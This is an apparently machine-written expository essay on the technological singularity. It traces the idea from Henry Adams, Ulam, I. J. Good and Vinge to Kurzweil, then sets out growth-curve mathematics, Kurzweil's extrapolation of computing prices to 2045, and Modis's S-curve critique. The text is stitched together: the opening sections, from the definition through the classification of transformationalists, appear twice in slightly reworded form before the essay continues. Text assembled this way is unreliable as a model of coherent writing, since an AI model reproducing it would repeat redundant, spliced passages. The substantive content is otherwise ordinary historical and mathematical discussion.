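# The technological singularity and the debate over exponential progress

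## What the singularity claim says and where it came from

The technological singularity is a predicted point past which technical progress becomes too fast, or its products too alien, for people to foresee what comes next. Most versions centre on artificial intelligence (AI). Once AI is superhuman, meaning better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work, machines would do the inventing and people would no longer set the pace. Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point where a function stops behaving normally, for example by shooting up to infinity, and physicists use it for the centre of a black hole. Writers on technology have borrowed the word for several different ideas, so two people arguing about whether "the singularity" is coming may not mean the same thing by it.

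### From coal to thinking machines

The idea is older than the computer. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, the American historian Henry Adams looked for a law of history in the figures for coal. He estimated that the power the world drew from coal had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this rate against ocean steamers. In 1905 a passenger could hire the use of 30,000 horsepower to cross the ocean, and halving that every ten years gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which Adams thought close enough. He had no such figures for the eighteenth century and said that "theory may assume what it likes", perhaps a doubling every fifty years, perhaps every twenty-five. Extending the trend forward, he predicted that Americans of the year 2000 would control unlimited power and think in "complexities unimaginable to an earlier mind". He also wrote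 that the trend might break, because the human mind must reach its limits if it grows as a vegetable does. Sceptics have since made much the same objection.

Five years later, Adams tried to calculate a date in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay dated 1 January 1909 and collected in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. The essay divides history into phases of thought, and the length of each phase in years is the square root of the length of the one before. A Mechanical Phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, gave him an Electric Phase of about seventeen and a half years and then an Ethereal Phase of about four, which would bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921". If the Mechanical Phase lasted another hundred years, the same arithmetic gave about 2025. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports only the later date, which makes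 Adams look more prescient than he was. The method is also flawed because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Three hundred years are 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so counting in months would have given Adams an Electric Phase of only five years and a different final date.

The word itself appeared half a century later, in an obituary. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his late friend, one of the century's great mathematicians, about the accelerating progress of technology. It seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. These words are Ulam's one-sentence summary of the conversation, though later writers often attribute them to von Neumann. The sentence includes no date or mechanism, and no mention of thinking machines.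 Ulam had a mixed opinion of von Neumann as a forecaster. Von Neumann predicted the events leading up to the Second World War remarkably well, but afterwards he expected another calamity almost at once, which did not come.

I. J. Good, a mathematician working at Oxford and at the Atlas Computer Laboratory, supplied a mechanism. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.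 Good opens the paper by stating that humanity's survival depends on building such a machine early. Critics have mostly disputed the step from a better designer to an explosion, arguing that each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, applied the word "singularity" to the mechanism. In his list of writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he describes an opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni* as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". According to Fisher and Severini, he argued in it that the singularity was more certain than the technical route to it, which nobody could yet predict and which mattered little.

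*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre, is the longer and better-known statement. Vinge concluded from the steady improvement of computer hardware that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave calendar dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He explained why progress would then speed up with an analogy to evolution (reprinted on the blog Afflictor). Animals can solve problems and invent things, but often no faster than natural selection does, whereas people can model the world in their heads. Minds that were better still at this would shorten the time scale again, and would also create even more intelligent minds.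 Vinge held that no present model of reality is good enough to predict what happens beyond that point. *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), his notes for a talk, repeats the range of 2005 to 2030 and calls the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the fairly near future.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil started from the trend in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which became the most influential statement of the idea. In Fisher and Severini's summary, he grants that any single technology grows quickly for a time and then levels off, but a new technology then replaces it and rises more steeply. This "cascade of S-curves" keeps technology as a whole growing exponentially. Kurzweil calls this the law of accelerating returns and traces it back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang. He extrapolates the curve to predict a singularity in the mid-2040s,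 which he pictures as a fusion of human and machine intelligence.

### Three claims under one name

Adams and Kurzweil make the acceleration claim, that technical progress has been speeding up for a long time and will continue to do so. Ulam's sentence and much of Vinge's essay concern a horizon past which forecasts stop working. Good describes an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and machine capability rises rapidly as a result. The term has other senses too, and Fisher and Severini cite a count of nine overlapping ones by the researcher Anders Sandberg.

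Any of the three claims can be true while another is false. Suppose computing power keeps doubling every two years for another half century because more people and money go into it, but no machine ever designs a better machine. Then the acceleration claim holds without an intelligence explosion. There need not be a horizon either, at least for computing power, because a quantity with a constant doubling time is among the easiest to forecast. Good's argument does not depend on a trend. Progress could stagnate for a century before one laboratory built a machine good enough at design to start the loop.

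The horizon claim neither implies the other two nor follows from them. A single machine far more intelligent than any person might make the future unpredictable even if it never improved itself. An intelligence explosion need not make everything unpredictable, just as a weak chess player can predict that a grandmaster will win without being able to predict the moves.

Vinge's 1993 essay links all three claims in sequence, and each step needs its own support. The hardware trend is evidence of acceleration. Using it to date the arrival of superhuman intelligence requires the assumption that enough hardware leads to intelligence, and the horizon claim requires the further assumption that people cannot anticipate minds better than their own. In July 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the singularity had arrived, but he described it as one exponential curve with no decisive tipping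 point, which is much closer to Kurzweil's claim than to Good's.

### Four growth curves

"Accelerating" can mean several things, and the differences are mathematical. One short equation covers most of the shapes in dispute:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the level of technology, measured, for example, by computing power, economic output, or the ability of the best AI system. The left side, dA/dt, is how fast A is rising at a given moment. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the growth exponent p determines how strongly growth depends on the level already reached.

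With p = 0, there is no feedback, and A rises by the same amount every year. With p between 0 and 1, growth never stops, but each doubling takes longer than the last. With p = 1, growth is exponential, so A grows by a constant percentage and doubles about every 0.69/k years. With p above 1, growth is hyperbolic. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. If g is the initial growth rate, then in the formula A reaches infinity after 1/((p − 1)g) years.

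Super-exponential growth is the wider term for any growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking. It need not reach infinity. If the growth rate rises by a fixed percentage each year, so that k is no longer constant, A will eventually exceed every exponential but remain finite on every date.

Adding a limiting factor to the exponential equation gives an S-curve: dA/dt = kA(1 − A/C), where C is a ceiling on A. While A is small compared with C, the factor in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As A approaches C, the factor approaches zero and growth slows to a stop.

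All four curves in the example below start at 1 and initially grow at 2% a year. The S-curve has a ceiling of 10, the super-exponential curve's growth rate itself grows by 2% a year, and the hyperbolic curve has p = 2.

| Year | S-curve | Exponential | Super-exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 1.48 | 1.49 | 1.64 | 1.67 |
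| 40 | 2.13 | 2.23 | 3.41 | 5.00 |
| 49 | 2.48 | 2.66 | 5.28 | 50.0 |
| 100 | 5.06 | 7.39 | 595 | no value |

After ten years, the highest and lowest curves are less than 3% apart. Nobody can measure something as vague as "the level of technology" that precisely, so we could not distinguish these futures using a decade of data. The S-curve and the exponential stay close for much longer, differing by only about 7% at year 49. By year 200, the exponential has passed 54, while the S-curve has flattened out near 9.

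The date at which the hyperbolic curve becomes infinite also depends heavily on the exponent p. With the same starting point and initial growth, that date is year 50 if p = 2, year 100 if p = 1.5, and year 500 if p = 1.1. A singularity date estimated by fitting such a curve is therefore very sensitive to an exponent that is hard to estimate precisely.

Almost no one who uses a model of this kind expects anything real to become infinite. In the p = 2 case the first doubling takes 25 years, the next twelve and a half, and the twentieth about 25 minutes. Factories, power stations and experiments do not double that fast. At year 100 the formula gives minus one, which is meaningless as a level of technology. Modellers therefore treat the date at which the formula reaches infinity as the latest point by which the equation must have failed, because something it leaves out, such as energy, materials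 or the time an experiment takes, has begun to limit growth. The model's serious prediction is the large speed-up before that date. Adams reasoned in a similar way. He wrote of "a straight line to infinity" for the twentieth century, but he expected a change of phase, like water turning to steam, followed either by a long stationary period or by human control of "cosmic forces".

### Who disagrees, and about what

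The early part of a curve fits several futures, so people have to choose between them partly on other grounds, which Fisher and Severini think are largely philosophical. They sort the parties by whether they believe AI will transform society, and set aside whether the change would be good or bad. Transformationalists expect AI to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Fisher and Severini mean AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks, and expect society to change profoundly as a result. Sceptics doubt that AI can or will meet these expectations. Each side has a strong and a weak form, depending on how much risk of error its members will accept.

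Strong transformationalists hold that the change is inevitable, and the study places Vinge and Kurzweil in this group. Weak transformationalists call it likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for instance, made it conditional in 2009 on present trends continuing and superintelligence being technically feasible. Vinge's classification seems doubtful to me because he gave a talk in 2007 titled "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?" and by 2010 was describing the singularity only as the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

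## What the singularity claim says and where it came from

The technological singularity is a predicted point past which technical progress becomes too fast, or its products too alien, for people to foresee what comes next. Most versions of the prediction centre on artificial intelligence (AI). In these versions, once AI is superhuman, meaning better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work, machines will do the inventing and people will no longer set the pace. Mathematicians use the word "singularity" for a point at which a function stops behaving normally, for example by shooting up to infinity, and physicists use it for the centre of a black hole. Writers on technology have borrowed it for several ideas, so people who disagree about whether "the singularity" is coming may mean different things by it.

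### From coal to thinking machines

The idea is older than the computer. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, the American historian Henry Adams looked for a law of history in the figures for coal. He estimated that the power the world drew from coal had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this rate against ocean steamers. A passenger in 1905 could hire the use of 30,000 horsepower to cross the ocean, and halving that every ten years gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which Adams thought close enough. He had no such figures for the eighteenth century and said that "theory may assume what it likes", perhaps a doubling every fifty years, perhaps every twenty-five. Extending the trend forward, he predicted that Americans of the year 2000 would control unlimited power and think in "complexities unimaginable to an earlier mind". But he also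 wrote that if the human mind grew as a vegetable does, it must reach its limits. Sceptics have made much the same objection ever since.

Five years later, Adams tried to calculate a date. His essay "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", which he dated 1 January 1909 and which now appears in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, divides history into phases of thought, each lasting the square root of the number of years in the phase before it. From a Mechanical Phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, he calculated an Electric Phase of about seventeen and a half years and then an Ethereal Phase of about four, which would bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921". If the Mechanical Phase lasted another hundred years, the same arithmetic gave about 2025. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) gives the prediction as "by or before the year 2025", which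 obscures how soon Adams thought the end might come. The method also has a mathematical flaw, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. If Adams had counted the Mechanical Phase as 3,600 months, the Electric Phase would have lasted 60 months, or five years, and he would have reached a different date.

The word "singularity" appeared half a century later in an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Later writers often attribute these words to von Neumann, but they are Ulam's one-sentence summary of the conversation. The sentence gives no date or mechanism and does not mention thinking machines. Ulam had a mixed opinion of von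 Neumann as a forecaster. Von Neumann predicted the events leading up to the Second World War remarkably well, but afterwards he expected another calamity almost at once, which did not come.

I. J. Good, a mathematician at Oxford and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, supplied a mechanism. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and these could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good opened the paper by claiming that humanity's survival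 depends on building such a machine early. Critics have mostly disputed that better designers would lead to an explosion, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, connected the word "singularity" to the mechanism. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* describes a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". According to Fisher and Severini, he argued in that piece that the singularity was more certain than the technical route to it, which nobody could yet predict and which did not much matter.

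The longer and better-known statement is Vinge (1993), *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. Vinge concluded from the steady improvement of computer hardware that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He explained why progress would then speed up with an analogy to evolution, in a passage reprinted on the blog Afflictor. Animals can solve problems and make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection works, whereas people can model the world in their heads. Minds even better at this would speed up progress again, and would create still more intelligent minds. Vinge thought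 no present model of reality was good enough to predict what would happen beyond that point. In *The Technological Singularity*, notes for a talk, Vinge (2010) repeated the range of 2005 to 2030 and called the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the fairly near future.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil started from the trend in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). As Fisher and Severini summarise it, he accepts that any single technology grows quickly for a time and then levels off, but argues that a new one then takes over and rises more steeply. This "cascade of S-curves" keeps technology as a whole growing exponentially. Kurzweil calls this the law of accelerating returns and traces it back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang. He extrapolates along that curve to a singularity in the mid-2040s, which he pictures as a fusion of human and machine intelligence.

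### Three claims under one name

Adams and Kurzweil make the acceleration claim, that technical progress has been speeding up for a long time and will continue to do so. Ulam's sentence and much of Vinge's essay concern a horizon, a point past which people can no longer make working forecasts. Good's claim is about cause and effect. In an intelligence explosion, AI improves AI, and machine capability rises rapidly as a result. The term has other senses too, and Fisher and Severini cite a count by the researcher Anders Sandberg of nine overlapping ones.

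Any of the three claims can be true while another is false. Suppose that computing power keeps doubling every two years for another half century because more people and more money go into it, but no machine ever designs a better machine. The acceleration claim would then be true without an intelligence explosion. There need not be a horizon either, at least for computing power, because a quantity with a constant doubling time is among the easiest to forecast. Good's argument doesn't depend on a trend. Progress could stagnate for a century before one laboratory built a machine good enough at design to start an intelligence explosion.

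The horizon claim is logically independent of the other two. A single machine far cleverer than any person might make the future unpredictable even if it never improved itself. An explosion, in turn, would not necessarily make everything unpredictable, just as a weak chess player who cannot foresee a grandmaster's moves can still foresee who will win.

Vinge's 1993 essay makes all three claims in sequence, but each needs its own support. The hardware trend is evidence of acceleration. Predicting a date for superhuman intelligence also requires assuming that enough hardware leads to intelligence, and the horizon claim requires assuming that people cannot anticipate minds better than their own. More recently, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived, but he described it as one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which is much closer to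 Kurzweil's claim than to Good's.

### Four growth curves

"Accelerating" can mean several things, and the differences are mathematical. One short equation covers most of the shapes in dispute:

dA/dt = kA^p

A is the level of technology, which can be measured in different ways, such as by computing power, economic output, or the ability of the best AI system. The derivative dA/dt is the speed at which A is rising at a given moment. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the growth exponent p determines how strongly the level already reached affects further growth.

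With p = 0 there is no feedback, and A rises by the same amount every year. With p between 0 and 1, growth never stops, but each doubling takes longer than the last. With p = 1, A grows exponentially, by a constant percentage each year, and doubles about every 0.69/k years. With p above 1, growth is hyperbolic. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. If g is the growth rate at the start, the formula makes A infinite after 1/((p − 1)g) years.

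Super-exponential growth is the broader term for any growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking. It need not reach infinity in finite time. For example, if the growth rate k rises by a fixed percentage each year, A eventually exceeds every exponential but is still finite on every date.

Adding a ceiling, C, to the exponential equation produces an S-curve: dA/dt = kA(1 − A/C). While A is small compared with C, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As A approaches C, that term approaches zero and growth slows toward zero.

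In the example below, all four curves start at 1 and initially grow by 2% a year. The S-curve has a ceiling of 10, the super-exponential curve's growth rate itself grows by 2% a year, and the hyperbolic curve has p = 2.

| Year | S-curve | Exponential | Super-exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 1.48 | 1.49 | 1.64 | 1.67 |
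| 40 | 2.13 | 2.23 | 3.41 | 5.00 |
| 49 | 2.48 | 2.66 | 5.28 | 50.0 |
| 100 | 5.06 | 7.39 | 595 | no value |

After ten years the highest and lowest curves are less than 3% apart. Nobody measures anything as vague as "the level of technology" that precisely, so nobody could distinguish these futures using a decade of data. The S-curve and the exponential stay close for much longer, differing by only about 7% at year 49. By year 200 the exponential has passed 54, while the S-curve has flattened near 9.

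The date at which the hyperbolic curve becomes infinite is also very sensitive to p. With the same starting point and initial growth, it is year 50 for p = 2, year 100 for p = 1.5, and year 500 for p = 1.1. Anyone who dates a singularity by fitting such a curve is therefore relying heavily on an exponent that is hard to estimate precisely.

Hardly anyone who uses such a model expects a real quantity to become infinite. In the p = 2 case the first doubling takes 25 years, the next twelve and a half, and the twentieth about 25 minutes. Factories, power stations and experiments do not double that fast. At year 100 the formula gives a technology level of minus one, which is meaningless. Modellers therefore treat the date when the formula reaches infinity as the latest point by which the equation must have failed, because something it leaves out, such as energy, materials or the time an experiment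 takes, has begun to limit growth. The model's serious claim is that progress speeds up greatly before then. Adams reasoned similarly. He wrote of "a straight line to infinity" for the twentieth century but expected a change of phase, like water turning to steam, followed either by a long stationary period or by human control of "cosmic forces".

### Who disagrees, and about what

The early part of a curve fits several futures, so people have to choose between them partly on other grounds, which Fisher and Severini think are largely philosophical. They sort people only by whether they expect AI to transform society, and set aside whether the change would be good or bad. Transformationalists expect AI to match or surpass people across a range of tasks, which Fisher and Severini call artificial general intelligence (AGI), and expect society to change profoundly as a result. Sceptics doubt that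 this can or will happen. Each side has a strong and a weak form, depending on how much risk of error its members will accept.

Strong transformationalists hold that the change is inevitable, and the study places Vinge and Kurzweil in this group. Weak transformationalists call it likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for instance, attached two conditions in 2009: present trends have to continue, and superintelligence has to be technically feasible. Vinge's later statements fit the weak form better. His 2007 talk was titled "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?", and by 2010 he was describing the singularity only as the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

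Weak sceptics also model the long run but choose a different curve. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, says that Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-curve for an exponential, and Kurzweil replies that they differ only over how soon the S-curves level off. But the ceiling of an S-curve is hard to predict. In 2005 Modis fitted one to internet adoption and expected it to settle at around 72% of the population; Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92% and still rising. Strong sceptics reject long-range modelling, though they need not be certain that no singularity will come. The philosopher Margaret Boden considers such long-range predictions meaningless or at best a distraction from nearer ones, and the economist Daron Acemoglu deliberately limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years.

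Fisher and Severini find three questions behind these positions that they regard as beyond scientific proof. One is whether a non-biological intelligence is possible, and whether people could recognise it. The philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn doubted that such an intelligence is possible, holding that intelligence may depend on features of living things. Their doubt is a weaker objection to Good's argument than it might seem, because he defined his machine by what it can do. If a machine designs better machines, the loop continues whether or not anyone would call the machine truly intelligent.

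Another question is how long a period a prediction may reasonably draw on and cover. Fisher and Severini say that a transformationalist must believe the historical process has stayed much the same over the very long run. Kurzweil needs that assumption because his curve begins at the Big Bang. Good does not need it, so the study conflates two claims that can be held separately.

Fisher and Severini describe the possible paths of progress by comparing the growth of innovations with the growth of bottlenecks, meaning problems that hold back everything that depends on solving them. If bottlenecks grow faster, progress stagnates. If the two keep pace, progress continues steadily. If innovations grow faster, each one makes the next easier to reach, and Fisher and Severini assign Kurzweil's law to this runaway case. That looks like a mistake, at least for plain exponential growth. In the growth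 equation, exponential growth has p = 1 and a constant doubling time, which fits the case where innovations and bottlenecks keep pace. Doublings come faster and faster only when p is above 1. The question of which path progress will take is also somewhat more open to evidence than they suggest, because one can try to estimate p from records of population, output and research.

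## Extending Moore's law to a date for the singularity

Kurzweil bases his date of 2045 mainly on the historical record of computing prices. The best-known part of that record is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later chairman of the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) treats this doubling as one episode in a longer history. He measures how many calculations per second a fixed sum of money buys, because that measure also reflects improvements in circuit design and applies to machines without transistors.

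### Fitting the curve

Kurzweil took 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and worked out how much speed $1,000 bought with each, in constant dollars. He plotted the results on a logarithmic scale, on which steady exponential growth looks like a straight line. His points curved upward. By his reading, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He fitted a formula in which $1,000 in year Y buys

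10^(6 × 3.4^((Y − 1900)/100) − 11)

calculations per second. This is super-exponential growth that stays finite on every date. The 3.4 sets the bend: the growth rate rises 3.4-fold per century, or about 1.2% a year. The formula gives these values:

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
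| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 8 months |

Kurzweil uses a simple model to explain why computing power per dollar, V, could grow faster than exponentially. He assumes that V is proportional to what engineers know about building computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V because engineers use existing machines to design new ones. This gives dV/dt = kV, which is ordinary exponential growth. He then adds the world's spending on computing, N, which also grows exponentially, so that dV/dt = kNV. The growth rate becomes kN, which rises with spending.

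The model assumes that the growth rate rises in step with spending. If so, the rate should have risen enormously during a century in which computing grew from the US census's tabulating machines into one of the world's largest industries, but in the fitted curve it rose only 3.4-fold. Something must have offset most of the effect of the extra spending. The most likely explanation is that each improvement was harder to find than the last, an objection critics also raise to Good's intelligence explosion.

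Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns applies the same reasoning to technology in general. He estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2001. A fixed ten-year doubling would give about 14,800 years, but he also expects the doubling time to shrink. Such a forecast is very hard to check because there is no unit for progress in general. Kurzweil bases his dates on calculations per second per dollar, which can be measured.

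### Matching the brain

To turn the curve into a date for human-level hardware, Kurzweil had to estimate how much computing a brain does. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second in each connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. By his formula, $1,000 buys that much computing in late 2023 and the equivalent of ten billion brains, roughly the whole human race, in 2049.

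Kurzweil later lowered the estimate slightly. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), a reply to the technology writer Kevin Kelly, he says he used four approaches based on working simulations of particular brain regions. Scaling these up to the whole brain gave between 10^14 and 10^16 calculations per second, and he took the top of the range to be conservative.

The Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec used a different method in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998). He started with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that do similar work, such as detecting edges and movement. He estimated that matching a retina takes about a billion instructions per second, and that matching the brain, which is about 100,000 times larger, takes 10^14. That is 1/200 of Kurzweil's 2001 figure, and it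 moves the date on Kurzweil's curve from 2023 to 2016.

Kurzweil argues that even errors of several orders of magnitude shift the date by relatively few years, and his own formula supports this. By that formula, $1,000 buys enough computing to match a brain in 2032 if the brain needs 1,000 times more than he estimated, and in 2014 if it needs 1,000 times less. An error of this size is quite possible. Kurzweil himself allows up to 10^19 calculations per second for copying a particular person's mind, as opposed to building a machine of general human ability.

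However, the date is this insensitive only because the formula's doubling times are so short. An error of a factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings, so with a constant doubling time of two years, it would move the date by about twenty years in either direction.

### From hardware to 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil has always said that hardware is necessary but not sufficient for human-level AI. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) predicted that a supercomputer would match the brain's processing power by 2010 and that a $1,000 machine would do so by around 2020. It allowed more time for software. Brain scanning would give researchers an effective model of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, and computers would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must be indistinguishable from a person in conversation, by 2029.

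The nine years between 2020 and 2029 therefore come from a forecast about neuroscience, not from the price curve. Kurzweil's evidence for that forecast was that scanners were improving quickly. Large language models have since made 2029 look less outlandish, but they learned mostly from text, without anyone first reverse-engineering the brain. This doesn't refute Kurzweil, because his reply to Kelly calls the brain route "an existence proof" that the software was obtainable within a couple of decades. But 2029 could turn out to be right for a reason that had little part in his original calculation.

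Kurzweil's date of 2045 depends on the threshold he chose. In the 2005 book, he expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s, which equals ten billion human brains at 10^16 each. He also expected the world to spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing, or a billion times $1,000. One year's new machines would then have a billion times the computing power of all living people, which he considered a profound enough change to call the singularity. He expected machines to overtake the combined capacity of all human brains in the early 2030s but did not count that as the singularity. If he had set the threshold at a million times human capacity, the date would have been about seven years earlier on his 2001 curve.

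Kurzweil (2024), in *The Singularity Is Nearer*, still puts the singularity at around 2045 but now describes people adding "millions of times" the computing power of their own biology by connecting their brains to machines elsewhere. This figure compares the extra computing attached to one person with that person's brain, whereas the earlier figure of a billion compares all the machines built in one year with all human brains, so the smaller number is not a thousandfold retreat. If people shared the machines of 2045 equally, each would have a billion brains' worth, so a million-fold enhancement would use only a thousandth of the total.

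Kurzweil himself has blurred the distinction between computing power and intelligence. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that by 2045 "we will multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with AI. The 2005 arithmetic compared raw computing power, so it doesn't support this claim unless we also assume that intelligence and computing power rise together.

### A chain of S-curves, or one large one

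Kurzweil's cascade of S-curves allows for the end of any single technology. In 2001 he predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019, when the parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide. He pointed out that computing had already moved through four technologies before integrated circuits: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He expected three-dimensional circuits to come next, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes.

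Critics often compare exponential growth to rabbits in a new habitat, which multiply until they run out of food. Kurzweil replies that technology doesn't use up its main resources, because better tools help engineers make still better tools and changing markets keep creating new problems to solve. He accepts that matter and energy limit how much computing is physically possible, but calculates that civilisation will not approach those limits this century.

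Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts with S-curves, accepts that progress comes as a chain of small S-curves, but argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that the chain can itself form one large S-curve, which also levels off. The stable chemical elements were discovered in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. In both cases, the waves together form a single larger curve. Past success in replacing old technologies would then not guarantee more. In *There Will Be No Singularity Extended* (2011), Modis also argues that slow periods separate the steps of such a chain, which would prevent runaway growth even if new technologies kept arriving.

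Modis also proposes a way to locate the present on the large curve. In his model, the small S-curves are short near the start, longest around the middle, and short again towards the end. A dock worker who noticed product names on a computer maker's boxes changing three times as often as before could infer that the technology was about 87% exhausted. Kurzweil interprets the same shortening of product cycles as acceleration.

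Timing alone can't settle this, because short cycles occur at both ends of Modis's curve. The size of the steps is more informative. Near the ceiling they should be getting smaller as well as shorter, but for computing per dollar they have been getting much larger. According to Kurzweil's 2024 book, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after adjusting for inflation. On a linear scale, more than 99.99% of the growth up to that point had happened since 2005.

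Kurzweil had written that many technologies were approaching the "knee" of the curve, where exponential growth starts to feel explosive. *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006) shows that an exponential has no such point by redrawing one curve at different scales. This weakens Modis's own most specific claim, which still relies on the knee. He picks the moment when growth began to look explosive in several completed or nearly completed cases, including American oil production and world population, and finds that it came at between 3% and 28% of the final ceiling. He concludes that any trend now at its knee has less than a 100-fold increase left. In 2012 he lowered the limit to about 14-fold.

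If computing was at its knee in 2005, as Kurzweil suggested, it has since exceeded Modis's looser limit more than a hundredfold. Modis could answer that the knee came later, but then the method sets no testable limit. Its underlying premise is that a process at less than 10% of its final size cannot have a serious impact on society. I think this is wrong for computing, because computers were already running payrolls and guiding spacecraft in the 1960s, when their power was a tiny fraction of what it later became.

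### The argument about milestones

Modis makes a stronger case against the other evidence in Kurzweil's 2005 book, a set of charts showing that the major events of history have come closer and closer together since the Big Bang. Modis collected most of the data himself, and he trusts it less than Kurzweil does. He explains that one list of milestones came without dates, so he supplied them. Another list consisted of his own guesses, and a third came from a biology professor's homework assignment on the internet. Kurzweil then added a list that was the average of thirteen of the others, and presented the total as fifteen independent sources.

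Before the book came out, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier had raised a related worry in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), where he questioned whether such trends can predict anything or whether the people who draw them are connecting arbitrarily chosen points. Modis points out that the pattern might arise from memory alone. People remember recent events better than distant ones, so any list they draw up will be crowded near the end. One woman, for example, told him that he should have included Facebook, which she considered as important as the internet.

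The milestones also give the wrong date. If each interval is a fixed fraction of the one before, the growth is hyperbolic. Modis fitted that pattern and projected new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. By 2022 they would be arriving every six days, with infinite change less than a year later. His alternative fit, which levels off, put the next milestone in 2033. The accelerating fit has plainly failed. The alternative is harder to judge, since nobody has a rule for deciding whether the language models of the early 2020s count as a milestone.

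In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil says that the milestone chart can't validly be extended into the future, and that its only purpose is to show that acceleration has happened. He says a trend may be extended only if the time axis is linear and new technologies are available to keep it going. This seems to me a reasonable defence of the 2045 date, which comes from computing prices, but it also removes much of the support for a general law running from the first molecules to the microchip.

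The law's scope has also narrowed in other ways. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that it "applies to all of technology". When Lanier objected that transport had stopped accelerating, Kurzweil answered on the website Edge that the exponential growth is specifically in the processing and movement of information, and that communication had taken over many of the purposes of travel. The 2024 book likewise states the law in terms of information technologies. This narrower claim is easier to defend, but the singularity he describes also requires rapid progress in nanotechnology and medicine, which have to work with physical materials and living bodies.

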